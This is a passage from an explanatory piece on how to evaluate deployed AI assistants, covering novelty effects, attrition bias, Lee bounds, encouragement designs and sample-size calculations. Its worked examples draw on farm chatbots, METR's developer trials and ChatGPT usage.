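Real ratings don't always fall over time. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Their ratings of its usefulness and competence each rose by 0.14 points a day, or about 0.56 points between the first and fifth conversations. The topic changed daily and everyone had the same number of sessions, so the increase might partly reflect the later topics. Still, novelty wearing off would alone have lowered the ratings.

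People in the trial also reacted at first against something unfamiliar. Two of the three groups had chatbots instructed to personalise their advice, and on the first day those groups were less inclined to take the advice than the group with an ordinary chatbot. For people whose chatbot drew on a survey they had filled in, the estimated gap shrank from 0.39 points to about 0.19 by the fifth day. A one-day trial would have made this kind of personalisation look about twice as off-putting as it was by the end of the week.

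Other studies found different patterns. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier research in which people had seven short chats with a chatbot over three weeks and liked it less as time went on. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), doctors rated a clinical assistant daily for five days, and their ratings of time saved showed no clear trend, but only 10 doctors completed all five days. Ratings could also stay flat if fading enthusiasm offsets the benefit of users getting better at asking questions.

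People's liking for a tool, their attachment to it and their performance with it can also change differently over a month. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) tested AI-made videos that show people a model of themselves exercising. The early boost to motivation levelled off, but participants still performed better than the control group after four weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people grew more attached to chatbots that sought a relationship with them, even as the quality of that relationship declined. Much of the increase in attachment came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Someone who keeps returning to an assistant, or is sad to lose it, may therefore enjoy it less than before.

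### Two groups of farmers in one season

The phone service in Odisha recorded how long each farmer listened, so its data on use don't depend on anyone's memory. Cole and colleagues recruited one group of farmers before the 2021 season and another in time for the 2022 season. Among those who received the service, average use was:

| | First group, 2021 | First group, 2022 | Second group, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
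| Season with the service | First | Second | First |
| Total minutes on the service | 27.7 | 16.3 | 22.3 |
| Minutes of messages sent | 95.9 | 70.2 | 69.5 |
| Calls answered | 55% | 40% | 49% |

An analyst who followed only the first group would see listening time fall by 11.4 minutes, or 41%, and might conclude that the novelty had worn off. But the service sent shorter messages in 2022, and the weather and the farmers' problems were different too. New farmers in 2022 faced the same season and the same shorter messages, so they show how much a farmer without a year's experience would have listened. In minutes, the fall divides into

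11.4 = 5.4 (2022 instead of 2021) + 6.0 (second season instead of first)

Nearly half of the apparent loss of interest was therefore unrelated to how long farmers had used the service. The share of message time that farmers heard supports this. The first group heard 28% of the message minutes sent in 2021 and 23% in 2022, while the new farmers heard 31%.

The six minutes measure the effect of experience only if the two groups would otherwise have behaved alike, but start times were not assigned at random. The groups came from partly different areas. Before the service began, 67% of the first group relied mainly on a basic phone, compared with 59% of the second, and the second group reported higher rice yields. Researchers also surveyed the first group about the 2021 harvest, which may have made those farmers more interested in calls or more tired of them.

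Farmers may listen less without benefiting less. A farmer who learned in 2021 how to treat her seed need not hear the message again in 2022. Farmers' reported practices are consistent with this. Among those who transplant rice seedlings, the first year's improvement held up in the second, at 0.11 SD. On a shorter list of practices that applied to everyone, the improvement slipped from 0.07 to 0.05 SD, and the second figure was not clearly different from zero. Neither measure fell nearly as much as listening, which fell by 41%.

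### Use over months and years

ChatGPT's early history shows how a temporary decline in use can mislead. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) groups users by when they signed up. The earliest users sent somewhat fewer messages over the course of 2023, and an evaluator who stopped there could have blamed fading novelty. But their use began to grow again in late 2024 and by mid-2025 was higher than ever. These figures include people who quit, so the growth isn't just a result of enthusiasts staying on. Chatterji and colleagues attribute it both to better models and to users slowly discovering new things to do with them. Following the same users through time can't separate those causes, because the models improved while the users gained experience.

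Anthropic (2026), which develops the AI model Claude, compared new and experienced users' conversations from the same week in February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when comparing the same kinds of task, and about 4 after also adjusting for the model, country and type of use. Experienced users may have learned to use Claude better, but the gap could also arise if skilled people signed up earlier or unsuccessful users left. Claude judged which conversations succeeded, so the result is neither user-reported nor an independent measure of the work.

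A gain can also disappear without any change in users' enthusiasm. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source software projects that began using Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In the first month, projects with Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. After two months the gain had gone. Warnings from automatic code checks had risen by 30% and the code's complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. Further analysis suggested that these problems slowed later work, which could explain why the gain faded even though the pattern looks like a novelty effect.

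However, the programmers chose when to adopt Cursor. If many adopted it at the start of a big push on their project, some of the initial surge and later decline would have happened anyway. The tools were also much weaker than current ones, so the effect may not be the same size with newer assistants.

### Starting people at different times

A lottery over starting dates removes the problem of people choosing their own moment. Imagine that a firm randomly divides its claims clerks into three groups, which get an assistant in January, April and July. Without it, clerks would handle 20 claims a day in January, 24 in April and 18 in July. The assistant adds 4 claims a day at first, 2 after three months and 1 after six:

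| | January | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| January starters | 24 | 26 | 19 |
| April starters | 20 | 28 | 20 |
| July starters | 20 | 24 | 22 |

A manager who watches only the January starters sees output rise and then fall sharply, mostly because of the season. The April column compares clerks in the same month. New users handle 4 more claims than clerks without the assistant, and users of three months handle 2 more. In July, clerks who have used the assistant longer handle fewer claims, going from 22 to 20 to 19. If the newest users were the slowest, the pattern would suggest learning. By July every clerk has the assistant, so the firm would need to keep some clerks waiting longer to measure the six-month effect directly.

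Repeated measurement shows how results change over time, but not always why. If novelty initially raises output by 3 claims and inexperience lowers it by 3, the early result is zero. The firm can learn more by tracking satisfaction, use and the quality of work separately. It could also give a random half of its experienced users a version with a new name and colours. If their output jumps and then falls back, novelty is the likely cause, because the new name and colours don't teach anyone how to handle claims. If output falls while errors accumulate, as in the Cursor projects, the clerks may be busy repairing earlier work.

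### Updates that restart the clock

The effect of novelty is harder to isolate when the tool keeps changing. Between its launch in late 2022 and the summer of 2025, ChatGPT went from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 through several other models, with smaller adjustments in between. A user who signed up two years ago may have first used the current model last week, so evaluators can no longer tell from her sign-up date how much of her reaction is due to novelty.

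Some updates cause both a temporary and a lasting change in use. Before ChatGPT got new image tools in spring 2025, images and other media made up a few per cent of messages. Their share rose sharply in April, then fell back to just over 7%, still well above its old level. An evaluator could have overestimated the lasting demand by measuring in April, or missed it by dismissing the whole increase as novelty.

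Frequent updates can keep ratings above the level at which they would otherwise settle. In the earlier formula, suppose that an update every eight weeks adds 0.4 points of enthusiasm, which again halves every four weeks. Ratings will then average about 0.3 points above the settled level for as long as the updates continue. A firm buying one fixed version should not count those 0.3 points.

Updates can also temporarily reduce performance if users have to unlearn habits that suited the old model. Evaluators should therefore record the date of every change and, where the developer allows it, delay the update for a randomly chosen half of users. Comparing the two halves over the following weeks, until the next update, shows how much of the reaction lasts.

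## People who leave the trial or never answer

An assistant's average rating can rise even if no user changes their mind, because users who disliked it have left. Waiting for ratings to settle doesn't solve this, since later ratings come only from the users who stayed.

Suppose researchers offer a chatbot to half of a group of farmers, chosen by lottery. They can lose sight of a farmer in several ways, with different consequences:

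| | What the researchers still have | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| She stops using the chatbot | Her harvest | None, if they keep her in her group |
| She leaves the study | Only what they measured earlier | Biased if the two groups lose different people |
| She skips a question | Her other answers | Possibly biased, for that question only |
| She never enrols | Nothing | Fair, but only for the kind of people who enrol |

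Skipped questions are easy to overlook. In the first follow-up survey of the phone service in Odisha, 4,134 farmers told Cole and colleagues whether they had planted rice. Nearly all had, but the analysis of harvests covers only 3,835 farmers.

An analyst can also mistake a skipped question for an answer. Awan and colleagues compared 129 people who finished their survey of chatbot users with 108 who answered only part of it. They report that 81.4% of the finishers used AI daily, against 28.7% of the others. But their published counts imply that 66 of the 108 did not report how often they used AI, and the 28.7% counts all 66 as people who did not use it daily. Of the 42 who did report it, 31 (74%) used AI daily. The two groups were therefore much more alike than the published comparison suggests.

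When most people never answer, the results depend almost entirely on what one assumes about them. In the phone survey of Farmer.Chat's Kenyan users, 19% responded, and 78% of those said their season had been much better because of the chatbot. The true share could be anywhere from 15% (0.19 × 78%), if none of the others would have said so, to 96%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but the range can't be narrowed using the survey alone.

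### Asking only those who stayed

A survey of current users leaves out everyone who has quit. Take 1,000 shopkeepers who receive an AI adviser, with these invented effects on their average monthly profit over six months:

| | Shopkeepers at the start | Effect on monthly profit | Still using it after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained | 300 | +$20 | 270 |
| Unaffected | 400 | $0 | 200 |
| Lost | 300 | −$10 | 30 |
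| All | 1,000 | +$3 | 500 |

The average gain among the 500 remaining users is (270 × 20 − 30 × 10) ÷ 500 = $10.20. Even if each of them knew the adviser's effect exactly and reported it honestly, the average benefit in a survey would be more than three times the true average of $3.

An intention-to-treat comparison gives $3, because it compares all 1,000 shopkeepers who were offered the adviser, including the 270 who lost money and quit, with a control group. But the researchers must keep measuring people's profits after they quit, which a deployer can't do if it surveys people only inside the app.

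Awan and colleagues' survey is consistent with this pattern but doesn't prove it. Among 139 ChatGPT users, those who had used it for longer were slightly more satisfied, with a rank correlation of 0.18 (p = 0.036). The researchers suggest that dissatisfied users had already left. Long-standing users may also have learned to get more out of ChatGPT, or been more enthusiastic about it from the start. A one-time survey can't separate these explanations because it has no record of the people who left. Researchers would have to follow users from the day they signed up and keep surveying those who quit.

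The same problem affects comparisons between products. ChatGPT and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek had the same average user rating, 3.78 out of 5. But 56% of the ChatGPT users had used it for more than 18 months, while 54% of the DeepSeek users had started within the past six months. ChatGPT's unhappiest users may have already left, and DeepSeek's users may have rated it higher because it was new to them, so the equal ratings don't show that a new user would like both equally.

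### Putting limits on the damage

A lottery makes two groups alike at the start, but differential attrition can make them different by the end. Researchers usually check for it by comparing the groups' response rates, then comparing the respondents' characteristics, as recorded before the lottery. Similar ages, schooling and earlier harvests are reassuring, but the groups may still differ in something nobody recorded, such as patience.

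When response rates do differ, a method that the economist David Lee published in 2009 shows how much the missing people could matter. Suppose 1,000 farmers get a chatbot and 1,000 do not. After the harvest, 900 farmers with the chatbot answer the survey and report 1,020 kg on average, while 750 without it answer and report 1,000 kg. The apparent gain is 20 kg. To calculate *Lee bounds*, the researchers do the following:

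1. They subtract one response rate from the other. Here 90% − 75% = 15%, so the chatbot seems to have led an extra 150 people to answer, perhaps out of gratitude.
2. They work out what share of the chatbot group's answers came from these extra people: 150 ÷ 900 = 16.7%.
3. Nobody knows which answers those are, so they first suppose that the extra people had the largest harvests. They remove the top 150 and average the other 750.
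4. They then suppose the opposite, put the top 150 back and remove the bottom 150.
5. They compare each trimmed average with the control group's.

Suppose the bottom 150 harvests average 600 kg, the middle 600 average 1,000 kg and the top 150 average 1,520 kg.

| | With the chatbot | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,020 kg | 1,000 kg | +20 kg |
| After removing the top 150 | 920 kg | 1,000 kg | −80 kg |
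| After removing the bottom 150 | 1,104 kg | 1,000 kg | +104 kg |

The effect could be anything from a loss of 80 kg to a gain of 104 kg, before allowing for sampling error. This range applies only to farmers who would answer whichever group they were in, because the control group contains no answers from the others.

The range shrinks quickly as the response rates get closer. If 880 control farmers had answered, again averaging 1,000 kg, the researchers would remove only 20 harvests. If the top 20 averaged 1,900 kg and the bottom 20 averaged 300 kg, the limits would be 0 and +36 kg.

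The method assumes that the chatbot affects people's willingness to answer in only one direction. It may lead some people to answer who otherwise wouldn't have, but it must not lead anyone to refuse who otherwise would have answered. Suppose the chatbot makes 100 grateful farmers pick up the phone and 100 annoyed ones hang up. The response rates are equal, so the researchers trim nothing and report a single figure, even though the chatbot group's responses come from more contented farmers and fewer discontented ones. Equal response rates are therefore less reassuring for a product that people either love or hate.

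### Checking the missing farmers by satellite

In Odisha, about 20% of the farmers missed each follow-up survey, and 34% missed at least one. The two groups responded at almost the same rate. Each had 2,602 farmers, and at the first follow-up 2,078 of those with the phone service took part, compared with 2,062 of those without it, so Lee's method would remove only 16 answers. Some kinds of farmers were more likely to answer than others, but Cole and colleagues found no sign that this pattern differed between the groups.

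The service's call records give more reason for concern. Among farmers with access, those who took part in the first follow-up had spent an average of 29.9 minutes on the service that season, while the published averages imply about 19 minutes for those who did not take part. The survey therefore over-represents keen listeners. If the control farmers who answered would have been equally keen, the comparison is fair, but it measures the effect on farmers who are keener than average. If they would have been less keen, the estimated benefit is too high. Call records can't show which is true, because the control farmers had no access to the service.

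The researchers had satellite-based yield estimates for the main rice plot of every farmer, including those who never answered. They used these to test whether farmers with higher or lower yields were more likely to answer, and whether that relationship differed between the groups. They found no relationship between yield and answering, although in the second year the groups differed in one comparison, which concerned the questions about farming practices.

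They then estimated the service's effect on satellite yields twice, once for the farmers who had agreed to the survey and once for everyone recruited before the 2021 season:

| | Farmers who took part in the survey | All farmers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | +19 kg per hectare | +14 kg per hectare |
| 2022 | −12 kg per hectare | −13 kg per hectare |

In 2022 the missing farmers made no real difference to the estimate. In 2021 the estimate was somewhat higher among those who answered, which Cole and colleagues attribute partly to farmers who grew no rice and were less likely to respond. The gap of about 6 kg is only 0.2% of the average yield, and chance could explain it. But the satellite model understates differences in yield. If it shrank them to a third of their true size, the real gap would be 17 kg, which is not trivial compared with the 42 kg gain farmers reported that year. The tests make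 a large bias in the yield results unlikely, but they don't cover knowledge or profit, which satellites don't measure.

### Developers who would not work without AI

In the examples so far, people who got little from the tool were the most likely to leave or not answer. METR's second experiment with programmers lost the enthusiasts instead.

After its early-2025 trial found a slowdown, METR (2026) began another in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the original trial. They worked on over 800 tasks of their own choosing, and METR again randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. By then many developers were used to AI agents that could carry out whole programming tasks. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks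 for the same reason.

The ten returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks both figures probably understate the true speedup. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the data an unreliable signal of AI's current effect.

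Withheld tasks can lower the estimate. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her 10 hours without AI. AI would save her 1 hour on each of six tasks and 8 hours on each of the other four. She doesn't want to risk having to do those four without AI, so she submits only the six. The trial would show a saving of 10%, but AI would save her 38% of her time across all ten tasks. Random assignment worked properly for the six tasks, and an intention-to-treat analysis can't account for the four that were never randomized.

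After tasks were randomly assigned, developers were less likely to finish the ones where they couldn't use AI, and one developer finished none of them. If people give up on the tasks that take longest, the remaining unaided tasks will make work without AI look faster than it is, which again hides some of AI's benefit.

However, METR's conclusion relies partly on the developers' own beliefs. They held back tasks on which they *expected* AI to save a lot of time, and the early-2025 trial had shown how wrong such expectations can be. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data, gives some evidence that the new expectations had a basis. It found a speedup of 6% across all the developers, with 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted, before the lottery, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the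 rest. This evidence is weak because TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimenting and gives no confidence intervals.

TFD also roughly estimated the speedup with the missing work included. It assumed that half of the developers and half of the tasks were missing, and that AI helped with them about as much as it did in the most favourable parts of the data. This gave a speedup of 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to produce a high figure, but 20% is not an upper limit. One developer told METR about avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, a time saving of 90%, which is far more than any estimate TFD made from the submitted tasks.

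METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people who would have worked without AI for more money. The new and old studies therefore differ in both the tools used and who was willing to take part, and METR considers the new results very weak evidence of how much the speedup has grown.

Even the recorded times were doubtful. If a developer gives an agent a task, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result, she could record either 10 minutes or 50. Several developers told METR that they found such work hard to time, and some added that the quality of the finished code differed depending on whether they had used AI.

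METR has since tried a design in which every participant uses AI. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Because the task is fixed, participants can't withhold tasks, and they have less reason to refuse to take part when both groups get a capable model. But the pilot measures the speedup from using one model instead of another, not the speedup over working without AI, which the 2025 experiments tried to measure.

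### Leaving as a verdict

A developer who turns down paid work to avoid giving up AI has shown that she values it. In the late 1990s, the economist Tomas Philipson and the statistician Larry Hedges, and separately the economists James Heckman and Jeffrey Smith, explored how evaluators could use such choices as evidence. A trainee who quits a course has compared it with her alternatives and preferred one of them. Quitting has consequences for her, unlike giving an interviewer a polite answer. Her decision can also reflect things that researchers don't measure, such as boredom or the bus fare. On this view, an evaluator who treats dropouts only as a statistical nuisance loses information about the programme.

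People leave for reasons that have little to do with a programme's value. A trainee may quit because the course has already helped her find a job. A farmer may stop calling an advice line because she has learned what she needed, or because she has lost her phone. People also stay for poor reasons, such as their employer insisting on it.

Opt-outs are least informative when staying is free. Before the second season in Odisha, only 31 of the first 2,602 farmers recruited (1.2%) had opted out of the service. Yet during that season, about 16% did not listen to even one farming message for more than ten seconds. An evaluator could report either figure as the share who had left. Chatbot users can also leave without closing their accounts. Among Awan and colleagues' respondents, 82% used two or more assistants, so someone could move nearly all her work to a rival and still be counted as a user.

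People decide whether to stay or leave using the same guesses they use to answer a survey. A shopkeeper who wrongly credits her AI adviser with a good year will keep using it. Most of the programmers in METR's early-2025 trial kept using their AI editor although it had slowed them down, so their choice wasn't evidence that it saved time. Departures are most informative when people have had enough time to see the results, can leave easily and give up something by staying.

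### Reaching the people who did not answer

Pursuing every missing person is expensive, but pursuing a random few can do nearly as well. Suppose 700 of 1,000 farmers with a chatbot answer by phone and report 1,050 kg on average. The researchers draw 60 of the other 300 by lot and send interviewers to their homes. They find 50, whose harvests average 900 kg. Because these farmers stand for all 300, the estimate for the whole group is

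0.7 × 1,050 + 0.3 × 900 = 1,005 kg

The phone survey alone would have given an estimate 45 kg too high. The effective response rate is now 70% + 30% × (50 ÷ 60) = 95%, with 60 visits instead of 300. The researchers must make the same effort in the control group, or they will create differential attrition. Visiting only 60 farmers makes the estimate less precise, because each farmer they find represents six, and one unusual harvest can shift the average. The ten farmers they could not find may also be the most unusual.

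A cheaper step is to change how people are asked. Cole and colleagues randomly assigned farmers to a phone or face-to-face interview and switched them to the other method after a set number of failed attempts.

Paying people to respond helps less reliably. METR (2026) paid about 70% of the participants in its survey of technical workers an average of $200 each, but only around 2% of the people it emailed responded. Many participants complained of fatigue, and METR's first improvement would be to shorten the questionnaire. Researchers who pay can also vary the amount at random to learn about the people who don't respond. If a higher payment brings in many more people and the average answer stays the same, the people who needed more money probably resemble those who didn't. If the average changes, the people whom no payment would reach may differ even more. Payments need to be the same with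 and without the tool, and high enough to make the control group's task worth doing. METR's $50 an hour apparently wasn't enough for some developers.

Researchers can study the records people create as they work without needing anyone to answer a survey. METR has explored estimating productivity gains from 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff's sessions with Claude Code. But a person who gives up on an agent stops producing transcripts, so these logs, like a survey of current users, leave people out once they quit.

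Records of everyone's work, whatever tool they used, are better. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used 300 million logged events from 718 firms, including changes to code and calendar entries, to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match, partly because colleagues took longer to review what the agents had helped write. Engineers who disliked the tools remained in the data as long as they stayed at the firm. But the firms chose when to adopt AI, and all of them came from a single analytics platform, so the study left out firms that don't track their engineers this way.

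## How to design a trial of a deployed assistant

Suppose a ministry of agriculture has two years to decide whether to pay for a chatbot that advises maize farmers. It would offer the chatbot to half a million farmers at $2 each per year, and pilot users praised it in a survey. A trial can show whether farmers would harvest or earn more with the chatbot, if the researchers make most of their design choices before the first farmer opens the app.

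Evaluators should check that an assistant works before they test whether it improves people's lives. The Center for Global Development's *GenAI evaluation playbook brief* divides evaluation into four levels, which test whether the model performs as intended, whether the product keeps its users, whether it changes what they think, feel and do, and whether it improves outcomes such as income. For a farming assistant, a trial that measures harvests belongs to the fourth level, and would waste a season if the assistant gave the wrong planting dates. Good results at the first three levels can't replace that trial, however. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* warns that data on engagement and technical performance cannot show on their own whether an assistant improves people's lives.

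### From the decision to the analysis

The ministry will pay for every farmer on its list, including those who ignore the app, so it needs to know the average effect of *offering* the chatbot. It should also write down before the trial what result would lead it to buy. For example, it might buy the chatbot if the extra maize, minus the cost of extra fertiliser and labour, is worth more than $2 per farmer. A ministry choosing between two chatbots would need a different trial.

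The researchers then choose a *primary outcome*, the result they will use to judge whether the chatbot helped, and decide when to measure it. Here it could be the yield at the second harvest, when farmers have got used to the chatbot. For a tax adviser it could be income over a tax year, and for a tutor it could be the score in a final exam. They choose only one because, if they tested 20 outcomes at the 5% level, on average one would look significant by chance even if the chatbot had no effect.

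An increase in the primary outcome should also be clearly good or clearly bad. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen patients at a Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments. These patients received fewer prescriptions and more diagnostic tests. Chinese hospitals often overprescribe, so the drop in prescriptions may be an improvement, but some of the missing prescriptions may have been necessary. The researchers don't try to say whether patients were better off overall.

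Next, the researchers publicly register the plan, including which groups they will compare and how they will handle farmers missing from the final data. If yields disappoint and the researchers report farmers' confidence instead, readers can see that the outcome measure changed.

Whether to randomise people, teams or villages depends on how advice spreads. Among Farmer.Chat users who told 60 Decibels that they had recently shared the tool's advice, 35% said they had shared it with more than ten people. Suppose the ministry's chatbot raises yields by 80 kg per hectare, and neighbours without it gain half as much. A lottery among households in the same village would show a gain of only 40 kg per hectare, so the ministry should randomise whole villages. A firm whose staff share documents and prompts should randomise teams, but someone testing a private tax adviser can usually randomise individuals.

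A second lottery can measure how much the chatbot affects people without access to it. Chen and colleagues first randomly chose 117 of 179 doctors, then randomly gave half of those doctors' patients access to a chatbot. Patients without access received similar treatment whether or not their doctor also saw patients with access, which suggests the doctors had not changed their habits. The ministry could likewise randomly choose a few households in each chatbot village not to invite, and compare them with households in control villages.

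The control group should get whatever farmers would get if the ministry didn't buy the chatbot. If that is the existing radio programmes and extension visits, the researchers should leave those in place and record who uses them. If the ministry would otherwise pay for a telephone hotline, the control villages should get the hotline, which also makes them an active control.

Before the lottery, the researchers map fields and record the last harvest, phone ownership and any AI assistants that farmers already use. During the season, they collect usage logs, test farmers' knowledge and record their practices. If yields don't rise, these data help show where the expected chain of effects broke, a question the Center for Global Development recommends asking after a failed trial. At harvest, they measure yields the same way in both groups and add up what farmers spent. They should also ask users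 to rate the chatbot, because the ratings will help them judge later versions.

The main analysis is by intention to treat. The researchers should also report the chatbot's effect on two or three groups, named in advance, that it might make worse off, such as farmers who can't afford the recommended fertiliser without borrowing. This is expensive because detecting a difference in effect between two halves of the sample takes about four times as many farmers as detecting an overall effect of the same size. The difference has about twice the chance error of the overall effect.

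Finally, the ministry compares benefit with cost. Suppose control farmers harvest 2,000 kg per hectare from half a hectare each, and the offer raises yields by 4%, with a 95% interval from 1% to 7%. The average farmer gains 40 kg, worth $12 at $0.30 per kilogram. If she spends an extra $7 on fertiliser and labour, she is $5 better off, while the chatbot costs $2 per farmer. At the ends of the interval she would lose $4 or gain $14, so the ministry can expect the benefit to exceed the cost but can't rule out a loss.

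### Randomising the invitation

A deployer often can't withhold an assistant that is already available on everyone's phone, but can randomise who is encouraged to use it, for example through a training session or help with installation. This is called an *encouragement design*.

Suppose that 60% of invited farmers use the chatbot, and that 35% of uninvited farmers find it by themselves. Yields are 20 kg per hectare higher on average among the invited. The invitation changed whether people used the chatbot for only 25 farmers in every 100, so if it worked only by getting them to use it, they account for the whole gain:

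effect on those who respond = effect of the invitation on yield ÷ effect of the invitation on use = 20 ÷ 0.25 = 80 kg

The trial at the Chinese hospital used the same calculation. Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits when they had access, or 17.1%. Access reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%. No control patient could use this chatbot, so the reduction for those who used it was 4.6 ÷ 0.171 = 27 percentage points.

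The division is valid only if the invitation affects the outcome through use of the assistant and in no other way. The hospital also sent patients a message encouraging them to use the chatbot before their visit. If that message led some of them to prepare questions without opening the chatbot, the estimate of 27 points is too high. In a farm trial, a training session that also covers fertiliser would be a much worse invitation, because the fertiliser advice could affect the outcome by itself. The invitation must also not discourage anyone who would otherwise have used the assistant.

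The result applies only to people who use the assistant because they were invited. At the hospital, younger patients, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to use the chatbot. The 80 kg in the farm example doesn't measure the effect on enthusiasts who would have used the chatbot anyway, or on farmers who never would. Dividing doesn't make the evidence stronger, because it also increases the margin of error. If the 20 kg has a margin of error of 10 kg, the 80 kg has a margin of about 40 kg.

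### How many farmers the trial needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a chosen size, which they call 80% *power*, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two equal groups, the formula in J-PAL's *Power calculations* reduces to

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. An effect of 0.2 SD takes 392 people per group, and an effect of 0.05 SD takes 6,272. An effect a quarter as large takes 16 times as many people.

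Suppose the ministry wants to detect a 4% increase in yield, about the average for earlier digital services. If the standard deviation of yields is half their mean, a 4% increase is 0.08 standard deviations, and the trial needs 2,450 farmers per group, or 4,900 in all.

That number assumes a lottery among individual farmers. Farmers in the same village share rain, soil and markets, so a tenth farmer there adds less information than the first. The *intra-cluster correlation* is the share of all variation that lies between villages instead of within them. With m farmers per village and a correlation of ρ, the researchers must multiply the sample by

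1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Jakiela, in *Clustering*, gives correlations for neighbourhoods of Hyderabad in India, such as 0.01 for the assets of small businesses and 0.04 for borrowing from banks. Yields depend on the weather, so 0.05 is a reasonable guess for an example, though it could be higher:

| Farmers measured per village | Multiplier | Farmers needed | Villages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 5,880 | 1,176 |
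| 10 | 1.45 | 7,105 | about 710 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 9,555 | about 480 |

Visiting another farmer in the same village is usually cheaper than travelling to another village, so the best choice between adding farmers and adding villages depends on the budget. Measuring yields before the trial can also reduce the required sample, by about a quarter if last year's yields explain a quarter of the variation in this year's and the analysis adjusts for them.

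The ministry's 4% is an average over everyone offered the chatbot, so it already accounts for people who don't use it. Researchers who start from the expected gain among *users* must adjust for non-users themselves. J-PAL points out that if only half of the group uses the programme, the sample must be four times as large as it would be if everyone did. If only 17% use it, as at the hospital, the sample must be about 34 times as large.

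Detecting an effect on profit takes a far larger sample than detecting an effect on farming practices. Suppose half of farmers test their soil and the chatbot raises that share by 5 percentage points. The standard deviation (SD) of a yes-or-no outcome at 50% is 50 points, so the effect is 0.1 SD, and detecting it would take 1,568 farmers per group before adjusting for clustering by village. For profit, the SD among control businesses in the Kenyan trial of an AI adviser was about 1.1 times the monthly mean. If farms are similar, a 4% rise in profit is 0.036 SD, and detecting it would take about 11,900 farmers per group.

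Profit varies so much partly because it is a small difference between two large amounts. A farmer who sells maize for $100 after spending $80 makes $20. If she misremembers her sales by $5, her reported profit is off by a quarter.

Cheap services can therefore be worth buying even if their effects are too small for a trial to detect. If the average farmer makes a $200 profit from maize, a 1% increase would cover the chatbot's $2 cost, but detecting it would take about 190,000 farmers per group. AgriFocus Africa's *Harnessing the benefits of digital agriculture for smallholder farmers in East Africa* makes the same point about text messages, and describes a study that combines six programmes with over 128,000 farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. The ministry could also pool its trial with others, or measure whether farmers adopt a practice whose payoff agronomists already know. It should not treat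 "no significant effect on profit" as proof that the chatbot isn't worth $2.

### Trials under way in Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria

Three registered trials of farm chatbots show how researchers make these choices. Abate and other economists are testing Farmer.Chat in Kenya. Largely the same team is testing it in Ethiopia, under a plan entered in the AEA RCT Registry in 2026 as *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI*. Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo are testing a different chatbot with maize farmers in northern Nigeria (*AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, 2026). None of the three trials has published results.

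| | Kenya | Ethiopia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned size | 600 villages, 3,000 observations | 317 villages, about 2,600 households | 240 villages, 1,680 households |
| Groups | Chatbot; motivational video; both; neither | Extension workers trained to use the chatbot; the same, plus encouragement to sign up farmers; neither | Chatbot with fixed forecasts; chatbot that explains risk; the same plus a video; the same plus an investment game |
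| Primary outcomes | Use of extension; knowledge and practices; ability to make decisions | Use of the chatbot; knowledge; confidence; practices; productivity | Fertiliser use and management; trust, satisfaction and sense of control; yield and gross margin |
| Secondary outcomes | Productivity; income and consumption; food security and nutrition | Opinions of the chatbot; food security and consumption; anxiety about technology; aspirations | Use of the chatbot; understanding of risk |
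| Start and end | September 2025 to March 2027 | May 2026 to January 2028 | May 2026 to December 2027 |

In the Kenya trial, productivity and income are only secondary outcomes, so the trial could succeed on all its primary outcomes without farmers harvesting any more maize. This ranking makes sense given the trial's size. With five households per village and a within-village correlation of 0.05, comparing the 300 villages that have the chatbot with the 300 that don't could detect effects down to about 0.11 SD. If yields vary as in the ministry's example, that is a gain of about 5.6%, more than earlier digital services achieved on average. The chatbot may therefore be as good as those services even if the trial finds no clear effect on yields.

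The Ethiopian researchers expect to detect a change in yearly farm revenue as small as 0.18 SD, or about 21% of the average. That is about five times the 4% average yield gain of earlier services, so the trial would probably miss a modest success. They also expect to detect an effect on chemical fertiliser use as small as 0.17 SD, which they equate with 3.5 percentage points. But 45% of farmers already use it, and at that rate 0.17 SD of a yes-or-no outcome is about 8.5 points. Unless they measure fertiliser use in some other way, the trial is less sensitive to changes in it than it appears.

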